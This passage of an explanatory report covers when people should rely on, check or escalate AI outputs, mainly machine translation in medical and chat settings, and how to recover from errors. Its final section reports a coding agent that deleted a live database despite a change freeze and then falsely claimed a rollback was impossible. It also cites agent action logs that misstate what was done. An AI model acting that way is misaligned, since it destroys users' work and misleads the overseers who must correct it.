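The researchers picked error-prone sentences, so harmful errors should be much rarer in ordinary use. The 2019 evaluation of Google Translate found them in 2% of Spanish sentences and 8% of Chinese ones. At the 8% rate, 80 of every 1,000 sentences would contain a harmful error. The tool would warn about 62 of them and miss 18, and would also warn about 339 of the 920 other sentences. The risk of a harmful error would be 15.5% when the tool gives a warning (62 of 401) and 3.0% when it doesn't (18 of 599). At the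 2% rate, the same calculation gives 4.1% and 0.7%.

Now suppose that going to a person costs 5 and the check costs 0.5:

| Chance of a harmful error | Cost of the error | Rely | Check first | Go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 100 | 8 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 2% | 100 | 2 | 2.8 | 5 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 6.8 | 5 |

Checking costs least in the first row, relying costs least in the second, and going to a person costs least in the third. The check is not worth its cost in the last two rows because its result would not change the decision. In the second row, relying on a sentence costs only 4.1 on average even after a warning, less than the cost of going to a person. In the third, relying costs about 7 even after a clean label, so the physician should call someone whatever the label.

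This is only an illustration, because the costs are invented and the sample is tiny. If the tool had given its best label to one more of the nine harmful translations, checking in the first row would have cost 5.1, and going to a person would have cost less. Small changes to the boundaries between labels could also change which label a translation gets. The researchers set these boundaries using 125 sentences from simulated medical conversations. On a scale from −1 to 1, the middle label covered only scores from 0.072 to 0.101, yet ten of the 28 translations fell in that range. The tool might also perform differently on ordinary sentences or in Spanish. In a US hospital, a qualified translator normally has to review a discharge sheet whatever the result of the calculation.

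### When a check is worth doing

Without a check, the user should rely on the output if p is below H/L, which is 5% when the loss from an error is 100. The check replaces this threshold with two. In the example, the user should rely on the output if p is below 3.1%, check it if p is between 3.1% and 11.0%, and go to a person if p is higher. If the loss from an error is 1,000, the thresholds fall to 0.3% and 1.2%. The user only needs to know which range p falls in.

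Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to test for a disease. Pauker and Kassirer showed that an imperfect test creates two thresholds for the probability of disease, as *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains. Doctors should rule out the disease below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. In *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013) calculated both thresholds for patients with fever in rural Burkina Faso. Counting only deaths, they found that testing made sense in the rainy season for patients aged five or over, because malaria caused about 25% of their fevers, between the thresholds of 3% and 61%. In younger children it caused 63% of fevers, far above their upper threshold of 3.2%, so a nurse should treat them without testing. Even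 after a negative test, their remaining risk of malaria would have justified treatment.

There is also a limit to how much a check can be worth. Let s be the share of harmful outputs that trigger a warning and f the share of harmless ones that do. The check is most useful when p equals H/L, where relying and going to a person cost the same. Setting the cost of checking equal to H at that point gives the highest price worth paying:

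k = H(s − f)(1 − H/L).

With the figures above, that is 5 × 0.41 × 0.95, or about 1.9. A check that imposes a greater burden than this is not worth doing at any error rate. The most important part of the formula is s − f, the gap between the two warning rates. A tool that warns about everything catches every error but has a gap of zero, so it is worthless as a check. If the physician consulted a person only after the worst label, the gap would fall from 41 percentage points to 12, and the check would be worth at most about 0.6.

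### From one sentence to a whole sheet

A small risk per sentence can become a large one over a document. If errors are independent, the chance that a document of n sentences contains at least one harmful error is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For a sheet of 20 sentences, the results are:

| Chance of a harmful error per sentence | Sheets with a harmful error, no checks | Sheets with a harmful error, translator corrects sentences with warnings |
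|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33% | 9% |
| 8% | 81% | 30% |

Errors are probably not fully independent, since the same abbreviation or drug name can cause several. In the Seattle evaluation of machine-translated instructions, 41% of the Vietnamese sections contained a clinically impactful error, and each set of instructions had about 4.4 sections. If errors were independent, about 90% of the sets would have contained at least one, but the actual figure was 82%. Some clustering of errors would explain the difference, as would sets of unequal length. The formula therefore overstates the risk somewhat, but a long document is still unsafe.

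The cost of human review also depends on the length of the text, because much of that cost comes from reaching the reviewer. Suppose a translator's review costs 5 for a single sentence and 30 for a sheet of 20. With p at 2% and L at 100, relying on one sentence has an expected loss of 2, so the physician should rely on it. Relying on the whole sheet has an expected loss of 40, so she should send it to the translator. The tool would rarely let her avoid calling the translator, because it would give an average of 7.5 warnings per sheet. If the warnings were independent, fewer than one sheet in 10,000 would have none.

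### Where the rule can mislead

The calculation depends on numbers that users rarely have. Suppose a hospital checks 50 translated sentences and finds one harmful error. The true rate of harmful errors could be anywhere from almost zero to about 11%. Given that range, either relying or checking could be best if the loss from an error is 100, and any of the three choices could be best if the loss is 1,000.

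Combining two checks may help less than expected. If each misses 22% of harmful errors, both will miss only about 5% if their misses are independent, but still 22% if they miss the same errors. Backtranslations from two different systems can miss the same error, as with "Dress the wound every day". A second check also adds false alarms, so a user who calls a person after either warning may make many more calls and catch no more errors.

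People make mistakes too. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, include the person's own accuracy in a similar rule. If the person leaves a harmful error in a share h of cases, going to a person costs H + hL, and without a check the user should rely on the system when p is below

h + H/L.

As the stakes rise, H/L shrinks towards zero, and the choice depends on whether the person or the system makes fewer harmful errors. The person's errors can therefore change the decision. In the example with p at 2% and L at 1,000, going to a person cost the least. But if the person leaves a harmful error in 1% of sentences, going to a person costs 15, relying on the system still costs 20, and checking first costs 10.6. Checking is now best because sentences with a clean label have a risk of only 0.7%, lower than the person's 1%. The professional translations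 in Seattle contained enough errors to make this a realistic concern.

The rule also doesn't specify whose losses to count. Suppose p is 8% and an error harms the patient by 100 units, but the physician gives that harm only a tenth of its weight. She calculates an expected loss of 0.8 from relying on the system, so she relies on it. The full expected loss is 8, almost twice that of checking first. Even people who try to count every loss have to decide how much each harm matters. When Bisoffi and colleagues added the price of tests and drugs, testing older patients in the rainy season no longer seemed worthwhile. The test cost €0.71 and was worth at most €0.64, a figure that depended on valuing each death averted at €3,150. Giving these patients the standard drug without a test was also too expensive, but giving them a cheaper combination was not.

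### Relying too often or in the wrong cases

A user can get these decisions wrong by setting the threshold badly or by misjudging which outputs are risky. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure the loss from each mistake separately. They look at cases where a person and a system disagree, and compare the person's decisions with those of an ideal decision-maker who always chooses the answer more likely to be right. They then calculate how well the ideal decision-maker would do if it had to follow the system exactly as often as the person did.

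Suppose a person and a system disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the system is right on 60. A perfect judge would follow the system on only those 60 and get all 100 right. The person actually follows it on 70 questions, 45 of which it gets right, and is right on 15 of the other 30. That makes 60 right answers, the same as always following the system. A perfect judge who also had to follow the system 70 times would get 90 right. The person therefore loses 10 right answers by following the system too often and another 30 by following it on the wrong questions.

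Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, in which people answered law school admission questions with advice from an AI. That paper suggested that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI too often but found that this hurt their performance only a little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The main estimate probably exaggerates that loss because it treats every case as fully predictable, but the researchers report reaching the same conclusions with a more cautious method.

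This suggests that telling users to trust a system more or less would often achieve little, and that they need better ways to spot its errors. The exception is a system whose judgements are nearly always better than its users'. Guo and colleagues reanalysed another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, in which the AI outperformed people so consistently that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from also consulting the person.

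### Systems that decline to answer

A system can apply a rule of this kind itself and decline to answer (abstain) when it is unsure. The classic version is Chow's rule, from 1970, under which a system should answer only when its confidence is above 1 − c, where c is the loss from declining and a wrong answer has a loss of 1. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, which means answering only above 80%. If declining sends the user to a person, c is H/L. With H at 5, the system should answer only above 95% when the loss from an error is 100, and only above 99.5% when it is 1,000. Because this loss differs between users, a developer who sets one threshold for everybody will suit some of them badly.

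Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that the rule is unsuitable when confidence scores are only estimates, as they normally are. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) adds that the costs are usually unknown. A practical alternative is to try several thresholds on old material with known answers. A hospital could count how many sentences each threshold would send to a translator and how many harmful errors would remain, then use those counts to choose a threshold.

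Developers could also train a system to suit people who follow such a rule. In one artificial test by Bansal and colleagues, this reduced a simple model's accuracy from 86% to 69% but raised the combined score of the model and a simulated user from 0.593 to 0.654. The combined score rose because the user could accept more of the model's right answers without redoing the work. But it fell on all four real datasets, so the idea needs better evidence.

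Translation systems can pass difficult sentences to another system instead of a person. In *Translate Smart, not Hard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) used a small model by default and a larger one when the estimated translation quality was low. The combination matched the larger model's quality but used that model for only 30% to 50% of the examples. The aim was to reduce computation, and equal average quality doesn't show that the combination catches the rare errors that could hurt a patient.

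Language models often guess when they should abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so that guessing can only help the score. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. At t = 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points. A model with a 95% chance of being right would gain 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points on average by answering, while one with an 85% chance would lose 0.5 on average and should abstain.

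*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by giving 4,326 factual questions, many of them obscure, to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more often when the instructions gave more credit for abstaining. But when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 times as many points as a right answer earned, they all scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Scores improved when each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. A user can therefore make a model more cautious by stating the stakes, but cannot assume that it will be cautious enough.

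These models are no longer the newest, but *Twin Worlds* (August 2026) still describes reliable abstention as a challenge, even for large models. Models can also abstain too readily. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), models were given two-choice questions that they had declined when "Unknown" was an option. Without that option, they got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper treats this as evidence that the models could have answered. However, a model would also get 66% by knowing about a third of the answers and guessing the rest. At that accuracy, declining was the right response for a user who needs to be 95% sure.

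The reasons models give for abstaining may be less useful. When the researchers asked models why they had declined to answer, the explanation was that the question was unanswerable at least 94.6% of the time. A physician who got such a reply about a sentence on her sheet might waste time rewriting clear English. Sometimes the sentence is the problem, though, and a good system would point that out. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models know when not to answer, counts pointing out a problem with the question as abstaining. For the wound sentence, a translation app could similarly prompt the physician to choose which meaning of "dress" she intends.

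### Questions for the user

Few physicians will calculate expected costs at the end of a shift, but they can get most of the benefit by asking a few questions. The most important is how bad a plausible error would be. A rough answer is enough, because the decision depends much more on the scale of the harm than on small costs. In the worked example, doubling the cost of the check would not have changed any of the three decisions, while raising the cost of an error from 100 to 1,000 changed one from relying on the system to calling a person.

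Whether someone can correct the error in time also matters. A patient who reads the wrong dose at home may take it for a week before anyone notices, so the same mistranslation can do much more harm on a written sheet than in a conversation.

The check is worth doing when the physician would act differently depending on the result, and when it can reveal the kind of error she is worried about. If she would call an interpreter about an antibiotic dose even after a clean label, she should call straight away. The check is also a waste of time if she would use the translation even after a warning.

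Finally, she should ask what the patient will have if she doesn't use the translation. H is small if an interpreter is available within minutes, but it includes the harm of a night without instructions if nobody can help until tomorrow. Suppose the overnight wait raises H from 5 to 20, while p stays at 8% and L at 100. The expected loss is then 8 if she relies on the translation, 10.3 if she checks it first and 20 if she waits for a person, so relying is now the best choice, even on a sentence with a warning.

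## How do people repair a misunderstanding caused by a machine translation?

In a conversation, unlike with a discharge sheet, the other person replies within seconds, so both people have a chance to notice and correct an error. They often miss the error because a reply to a mistranslated message can still make perfect sense to the person who receives it.

### Grounding and repair

Grounding is how people in a conversation work together to establish that they have understood each other. It normally takes little effort. If someone asks "When can you come?" and hears "Tuesday", they take the relevant answer as evidence that the question was understood, and they move on. In Clark and Brennan's 1991 theory, the amount of evidence people want depends on the purpose of the conversation. A parent telling a babysitter about an allergy should want more evidence than a friend making small talk.

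Repair means finding and correcting a misunderstanding in a conversation. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), a study of how language models handle repair, describes two stages. First someone points to a problem, and then one of the speakers corrects it, sometimes several turns later. Speakers generally prefer to correct themselves before anyone asks, since that takes fewer turns. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) lists other responses to a failed message, such as rephrasing it or restarting the conversation.

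Machine translation makes misunderstandings harder to notice and repair. People usually can't read the words their partner received, so they don't know what needs correcting. In a text chat, they also can't see the puzzled look that would reveal a problem face to face. If neither person notices a misunderstanding, neither has a reason to start a repair, and *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) considers these misunderstandings the most consequential.

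### Nineteen translated chats

Robertson and Díaz asked 19 pairs of people to role-play a text chat. A tenant and a landlord discussed repairs, a cleaner and a client discussed safety at work, or a parent interviewed a nanny. Each pair had to settle a disagreement and agree on a time to meet. The landlord, client or parent always wrote in English. The other person wrote in Spanish, Farsi or Tagalog (five chats each) or in Igbo (four). The 2021 version of Google Translate translated every message, and participants saw only the translations of their partner's messages.

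Participants marked confusing messages with an emoji that their partner could not see. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed them and went through the transcript. The people who wrote in the other languages also knew English, so they could correct the translations by comparing them with the originals. This revealed errors that nobody had noticed during the chat. Their knowledge of English also made the chats somewhat easier than real ones, because a bilingual person can sometimes work out the intended meaning of a clumsy literal translation.

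Ten of the 19 pairs agreed on a time. Of the 628 turns in the chats, 236 (38%) caused confusion or misunderstanding, or had a translation that a participant later corrected. The share that caused confusion or misunderstanding was probably lower, since people could also correct a translation that their partner had understood.

The researchers counted how people responded when a message confused them:

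| Response | Turns |
|---|---|
| Ignored the confusing part | 60 |
| Guessed the meaning | 21 |
| Asked for clarification | 20 |
| Replied in general terms | 3 |
| Repeated their own message | 3 |
| Simplified their own message | 2 |

The counts are rough because they depend partly on what people mentioned in the interviews. Even so, ignoring and guessing make up 81 of the 109 responses (74%), and asking makes up only 18%.

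People can often work around a mistranslation by guessing the intended word or by following the conversation from the sentences that make sense. One participant read that the other person had no CPR training but that "if you can pay for the training, you can take a class". The participant guessed that the second "you" should have been "I" and that the other person was offering to take the class. Another participant thought that about half the sentences he received were wrong, but he could follow the conversation from the rest. Asking about each wrong sentence would have taken far longer.

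The sender can't see when the reader has skipped or guessed something. One person couldn't understand a message that seemed to be about roofs being out of use on Sundays, and replied by asking when the work could start. That reply fits almost any message about repairs, so the sender has no reason to explain again and may write the next message assuming the reader understood the last one. In two of the chats, the landlord knew there was a leak but struggled to find out how serious it was.

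A wrong guess can also go uncorrected. An Igbo speaker wished his partner a good time, but the system translated this into English as "I have a night time". His partner took it to mean he was happy with nights, and neither discovered the mistake during the chat.

### A cashew allergy

The most worrying exchange came in a job interview with a nanny. The parent wrote that one of the children had a cashew allergy, and asked whether the nanny had looked after children with allergies and had any training with an EpiPen, a device for injecting adrenaline. The nanny took the Igbo translation to mean that the child was stubborn, and replied in Igbo that he could handle them. The parent took this as confirmation that he could manage a severe allergy and moved on. The nanny told the researchers at the start of their interview that he had understood everything, but found out that he hadn't when he saw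 the transcript.

Both people behaved sensibly, given what they had read. "I can handle them" is a good answer to a question about a stubborn child and a plausible one to a question about an allergy, so the parent could not tell from it which question the nanny had received. The only clue was that he did not mention the EpiPen. As with teach-back, a reply is good evidence of understanding only if someone who had misunderstood would probably have replied differently. If the parent had asked what he would do if the child ate a cashew, an answer about strict rules and early bedtimes would have revealed the error.

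Robertson and Díaz point out that a real parent might have taken more care. In their chats, people rarely thought they had understood a mistranslation when they had not. Such mistakes may be more common in speech. Čechovič, Komorníková and colleagues (2025), in *Corpus of Cross-lingual Dialogues with Minutes and Detection of Misunderstandings*, studied 14 online meetings between pairs of people who spoke different languages and read each other's words in translation. Annotators marked 222 misunderstandings and attributed 36.5% of them to translation errors. In 42.9% of all the misunderstandings, the speakers showed no sign of having noticed.

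Two annotators worked on most of the meetings, so the total counts many misunderstandings twice. They also judged awareness from the transcript, where someone who notices a problem and lets it pass looks the same as someone who never noticed. People may therefore have noticed and ignored some of the 42.9%, as they did in the role-plays.

### Mistaking the translation for the person

Readers who notice something odd in a message still have to decide whether the machine or the other person is responsible. In one of Robertson and Díaz's chats, an Igbo-speaking tenant wrote "I have something to tell you", which was translated as "self-interest to talk". The landlord easily recognized this as a translation error. Later the tenant asked, "Please, when can you get someone to fix this ceiling?", which was translated as "Please hurry up and get someone to fix the ceiling." Because this mistranslation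 was fluent, the landlord assumed that the tenant had chosen those words, and their tone surprised him.

A participant in another chat described the messages he received as "abrupt", "demanding" and even "flirtatious", and others thought their partner was "blaming" them or "not respectful". An attempt at repair can cause a new misunderstanding. One person received a badly mistranslated clarifying question and concluded that their partner was tired of talking to them. A Spanish speaker wrote more formally than usual because the translated messages sounded formal, although the English originals were casual.

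Readers should hesitate before blaming the sender for a translated message that sounds rude, because the system may have introduced the rudeness. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 messages are truly rude, and the system makes 5% of the other 980 sound rude. The reader will see 69 rude-sounding messages, and 49 of them (71%) will have come from polite senders. These numbers are invented, but the translation is more likely to be the cause whenever the system makes polite messages sound rude more often than people write rude ones.

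A misunderstanding can have serious consequences when one person has power over the other, as a landlord or employer does. Robertson, Deng and colleagues, in *Three Directions for the Design of Human-Centered Machine Translation*, cite the wrongful arrest of a man after machine translation turned "good morning" in his Arabic social media post into "attack them" in Hebrew.

Knowing that a machine is translating helps somewhat. In a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, people blamed their partner less for errors if they believed a machine was translating than if they believed the partner was writing in a second language. But everyone in the role-plays knew about the machine, and some still mistook its errors for the other person's manner. Robertson and Díaz suggest that people forget about the translation as it becomes more fluent.

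### Why rewording is hard to control

Senders who realise that a message has failed often rephrase it. Participants in the role-plays had sound ideas about how to do this, such as avoiding long sentences, idioms and spelling mistakes, but found them hard to apply. People use figurative language without noticing, and when one participant wrote about "standing water", the system used a Farsi word for a person standing up. The system often failed to translate Igbo at all without its accent marks, which several participants didn't know how to type. Shortening messages also meant leaving out details that the reader might need.

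Rewording a message can also change its tone. One participant, playing a client who urgently needed a building cleaned, repeated the request in simpler and simpler words because the cleaner didn't seem to understand. He ended up with "I want this building cleaned by tomorrow", but told the researchers that he would have asked a real cleaner, "can you please clean the building for me?" The simpler version may have got the main point across, but as an order. Zouhar and colleagues also found that when people reworded messages for web forms, their English moved away from what they had meant to send.

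Speech gives people more ways to notice and repair a misunderstanding. *Effect of Machine Translation in Interlingual Conversation* (Hara and Iqbal, 2015) reported on 23 pairs who made up stories together over a video call with translated speech. Of the 46 participants, 39 mentioned changing the way they spoke and 29 mentioned repeating or rephrasing. Captions showed them what the system had heard, so they could anticipate translation errors. They could also use a gesture or a look to ask for a repeat.

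Participants could not fix some errors, however they tried. More than half complained about names, and one German speaker could not get the system to recognise "Ava", which it repeatedly mistook for the German word for "but". Speaking slowly sometimes made things worse, because the system treated each pause as the end of a sentence. The French and German speakers felt that their conversations became more successful with practice, although their average rating stayed below the middle of the scale. The ratings measured how well people thought the conversations went and did not test whether they had understood each other.

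### Do people ask when they don't understand?

An older study seems to contradict the finding that people mostly ignore the problem or guess. In *Can you read this well?*, Condon and Miller analysed 506 messages from July 2002, when about 20 people tried an instant-messaging system that translated between English, Spanish and Portuguese. They concluded that people who noticed a failure of understanding openly asked and answered questions about meaning, such as "What does PKO mean?" They classed 27 messages as explicit repairs of this general kind, 21 of which concerned a problem understanding a specific message.

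But Condon and Miller had only the messages, which can't show whether a reader skipped a sentence or guessed its meaning. Robertson and Díaz learned about most of the skipping and guessing by interviewing people. Open repair was uncommon in both studies, making up 21 of 506 messages (4%) in Condon and Miller's and 20 of 628 turns (3%) in Robertson and Díaz's role-plays. The comparison is rough because the first figure includes answers and corrections as well as questions, but the two sets of chats may have been more alike than the studies' conclusions suggest.

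In the 2002 messages, people made explicit repairs more often when the task resembled the work for which they hoped to use the system. Two thirds of these repairs came from role-playing exercises of this kind, which made up only about a quarter of the messages. People also reworded 14 messages to prevent a misunderstanding, but never reworded one after a misunderstanding had become obvious. A few found that the system could not translate the English word "I" but could translate a lower-case "i", so they typed that instead.

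This group had unusual advantages. The system displayed the original next to the translation, and part of the participants' job was to evaluate the system, so they had good reason to discuss its mistakes. Someone in a job interview may be much less willing to admit that they haven't understood.

### Showing people where an error might be

Designers have usually tried to make translated chat feel like an ordinary chat in one language. Robertson and Díaz propose making the machine more visible instead, for example by presenting it as an interpreter who takes part in the conversation. Gao and colleagues' result suggests that this could reduce misplaced blame, but they varied what people believed, not how the chat looked. Making the machine visible also draws attention to people's language skills, which some would rather avoid because others may discriminate against them.

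A chat system can also warn people that a particular message may be mistranslated. In *An Investigation of Warning Erroneous Chat Translations in Cross-lingual Communication*, Li, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) studied how people perceive these warnings and concluded that they help make chat translation effective. A warning doesn't show the sender what to change, though.

Sible and Chiang (2025), in *Using Source-Side Confidence Estimation for Reliable Translation into Unfamiliar Languages*, tackle that problem by highlighting the words in the sender's own text that the system may have mistranslated. A translation model represents each word as a list of numbers. Their method calculates how much the probability of the finished translation would change if the numbers for one word changed slightly:

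U(xᵢ) = Σₖ |∂P(y | x) / ∂xᵢₖ|

Here x is the original sentence, y is its translation, and xᵢₖ is the kth number for word i. A high score means that the translation is sensitive to that word, which suggests that the model has low confidence in how to translate it. In one example, the tool highlighted "blooming", which the system had translated as a German verb instead of a noun. When the user selects the word, the tool suggests replacements such as "blossoming" and "flowering".

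The method found errors better than two alternatives that trace the system's word probabilities back to the original sentence, but it was still weak. Its best F1 score was 0.19, compared with 0.12 and 0.10, so it must miss most errors, raise mostly false alarms, or both. These figures depend on GPT-4o, which decided what counted as an error. Sible and Chiang did not test the tool with users. The tool picks replacements by their similarity to the original word, not by how well they translate. They may not help, since suggested rewordings did not improve translations in Zouhar and colleagues' experiment.

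A prototype called TranslatorBot combines several of these ideas. Robertson and colleagues designed it after analysing 119 frequent users' answers to a survey about how people judge translations. The bot sits in the chat and warns the sender if a message is very long or contains words that don't reappear after backtranslation. It can also warn when the original and the translation seem to express different feelings, which might have caught the impatient request about the ceiling. The evidence for the bot comes from the survey and some pilot tests, not from a comparison of chats with and without it.

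### Making it easier to ask

Asking for clarification means sending another message through the same translator. Participants in the meetings that Čechovič and colleagues studied complained that the system mistranslated remarks about the conversation itself, such as a question about who should speak first. Some of these mistranslations seemed to introduce a new topic.

A repair needs at least a question and an answer. If 80% of messages come through clearly and errors are independent, a repair succeeds at the first attempt only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). If the question always comes through, the chance rises to 80%. Robertson and Díaz suggest two ways to get the question through. An app could offer a set of professionally translated phrases, such as a request to reword the last message, or it could let the reader mark a word or sentence as unclear with a symbol that both people can see.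 Participants already marked unclear text with emojis for the researchers, but their partners never saw the emojis.

A visible mark would also help when the translations are much better in one direction than the other. After one Igbo–English chat, the Igbo speaker called it smooth, while his partner said she would have been very frustrated in real life. Someone who receives good translations may not understand why the other person keeps asking questions, and marks on several messages in a row would make the reason clear.

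None of this helps with the cashew allergy, because the nanny saw nothing to mark, so the sender has to ask for confirmation. Condon and Miller support asking directly, which designers of automated phone services long avoided because they expected callers to find it annoying. They cite a 1999 study of a train-times service, in which callers corrected the system's mistakes more often when it asked "Do you want to leave on Monday the 5th of January?" than when it included the date in its next question. Those callers heard the confirmation in their own language, however. In a translated chat, a mistranslated confirmation could get a confident "yes", so it is safer to ask for a specific answer, such as the name of the food the child can't eat.

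Confirming every message would make a chat tedious, so it makes sense to confirm only those about allergies, doses, prices and times. For the most important messages, people can switch to a tool with a fixed set of translated phrases. Robertson and Díaz cite studies in which patients and health workers preferred such tools to open-ended machine translation because they were more reliable.

### Translators that can ask questions

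A human interpreter who doesn't catch something can ask the speaker to repeat it. *Bridging the Usability Gap* (Fantinuoli, 2026) argues that machine interpreters lack this ability and typically produce the most probable translation, however doubtful it is. The paper proposes that they monitor their own confidence and, when it is low, ask the speaker to repeat, signal doubt or ask what a technical term means.

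These are proposals, and some carry risks. Fantinuoli gives a sample instruction suggesting that a language model use cautious wording or leave out passages when its confidence falls below a threshold. But leaving out a doubtful word could replace a visible error with a smooth sentence that is missing something. If that word were "cashew", the nanny would be better off with a clumsy sentence that made him ask.

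Language models can often recognise an ambiguous request, but *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that they rarely ask for clarification when answering questions. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that, in conversations about arranging blocks, people also hardly ever asked directly about ambiguous wording, even though they could then have to clarify things later. Language models did sometimes ask a well-aimed question straight away.

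Models can also improve a translation without asking anything, if they are given context about who is talking and why. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) tested ten systems on 5,624 scenarios adapted from film and television subtitles in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. A language model checked each translation against a list of requirements for meaning, intent and tone, and social fit. Every system did best on meaning and worst on social fit. In one case, Google Translate translated an Indonesian remark about being unable to change the past. A standard quality estimation system rated the Korean translation highly, but it met only two of the 23 requirements, mainly because it sounded too cold.

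On about 1,090 of the harder scenarios, seven language models met more of the requirements when they had fuller instructions:

| Instructions to the translator | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Translate the message | 36.4% |
| Also describe the situation | 40.3% |
| Also consider purpose and tone | 49.0% |
| Also include notes on the two cultures | 51.3% |

An app told that it was translating for a tenant and a landlord might therefore make fewer polite requests sound like orders. The evidence is indirect, because no real people took part in the conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the requirements and judged the results, and was also one of the ten systems in the main comparison. The cultural notes went into both the requirements and the fullest instructions, which may explain part of the last gain. The translators also couldn't ask the sender questions, so the study doesn't show whether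 asking would help.

A separate system could instead monitor the conversation and step in when there is an apparent misunderstanding. Čechovič and colleagues gave the English transcripts of their meetings to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is much older than current models, and asked it to find the misunderstandings. By their counts, it found 122 of 259 misunderstandings (47%), and 122 of its 158 warnings were right (77%), though they report the two percentages the other way round. A live system would have a harder task, because Gemini was given whole meetings, in translations that people had already revised.

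People would also have to be willing to correct a machine translator that misunderstood them. According to *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, they are less likely to start a repair when they know they are talking to an artificial agent. Users may therefore report few of the translator's errors, which is a reason for it to ask about a doubtful message before passing it on.

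## What does recovery require once a wrong output has been acted on?

People can often repair a misunderstanding in a translated chat with another message, but recovery takes more work once somebody has acted on the error. Suppose a translator reviews the Chinese discharge sheet the morning after the patient took it home, and finds that "one tablet twice a day" was translated as "two tablets once a day". The translator can easily correct the sheet, but the patient may already have taken two tablets at once.

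### The steps of recovery

The hospital now has several things to do, and each depends on something it should have arranged beforehand:

| Step | What people need | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the error | A reviewer, or an easy way for the patient to report a problem | The patient keeps following the wrong instruction |
| Find the cause | The exact English and Chinese texts, and the version of the system | Staff can't tell a mistranslation from unclear English |
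| Limit the damage | A way to stop using the output, and someone to call | The patient takes more wrong doses |
| Undo or correct | A saved earlier version, or an easy way to edit | Staff start again and may add new errors |
| Tell those affected | A list of who received the output | Relatives or other clinicians follow the old version |
| Adjust later reliance | A log of errors and the inputs that caused them | Staff distrust every output or none |

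The order of the recovery steps can change, and here someone should call the patient before anyone investigates the translation. That call needs a qualified interpreter, because a correction sent through the same system could contain another error. The hospital also needs to keep a copy of the translated sheet, since the system may translate the same English differently the next day. If the hospital archives all its translated sheets, staff can search for other patients who received the same sentence.

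*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, published in 2019 by Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft, addresses some of these needs in its 18 recommendations. It recommends that users be able to dismiss or correct a wrong output easily and find out why the system produced it. It also recommends inviting feedback and telling users when the system changes. The list predates today's agents, and no item deals specifically with saved states or irreversible actions.

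Even a full record helps only if people can find the error in it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of agents' step-by-step traces. It concludes that communicating the agent's process is important but that the traces have shortcomings, partly because people's idea of a correct result can change as they work. The record can also be wrong. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), eight people supervised agents, and the most frequent error was a mismatch between the agent's list of actions and what it had done. In one case, the list gave a travel date of 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July.

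### The deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent, which writes and runs code from plain-language instructions. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and called this unacceptable.

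The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not work. This was wrong, and Lemkin recovered his data. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that Replit had said a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, but that "the rollback did work". The evidence for the agent's false statement is Lemkin's own account, but it fits documentation Replit had published, quoted by The Stack, which listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, which may explain the mistake.

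To recover his records, Lemkin needed a saved state, and he also needed to doubt the agent's claim that they could not be restored. If he had believed it, he might have spent weeks rebuilding them. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. After an error, checking the database or the list of backups directly is safer than asking the agent what is left.

Within days, Masad announced that Replit would separate the live database from the development database, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent could only plan. SaaStr reports that the agent also gained access to the documentation on rollbacks. Separating the databases could have prevented the deletion, while access to the documentation would have helped only afterwards. SaaStr doubted that the changes would enforce a freeze.

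Saved states can expire, and restoring one removes good changes along with bad ones. Neon, which supplies Replit's databases, typically keeps their history for up to seven days, so someone who notices an error on the eighth day may be too late. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes a checkpoint as a snapshot of the whole project, including its code, files, conversation with the agent and connected databases. If a user restored Monday's customer database on Thursday, anyone who had signed up in between would disappear from it. Neon reduces this risk by letting the user preview the old state in a separate copy, where changes don't affect the live data.

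### How much can people restore?

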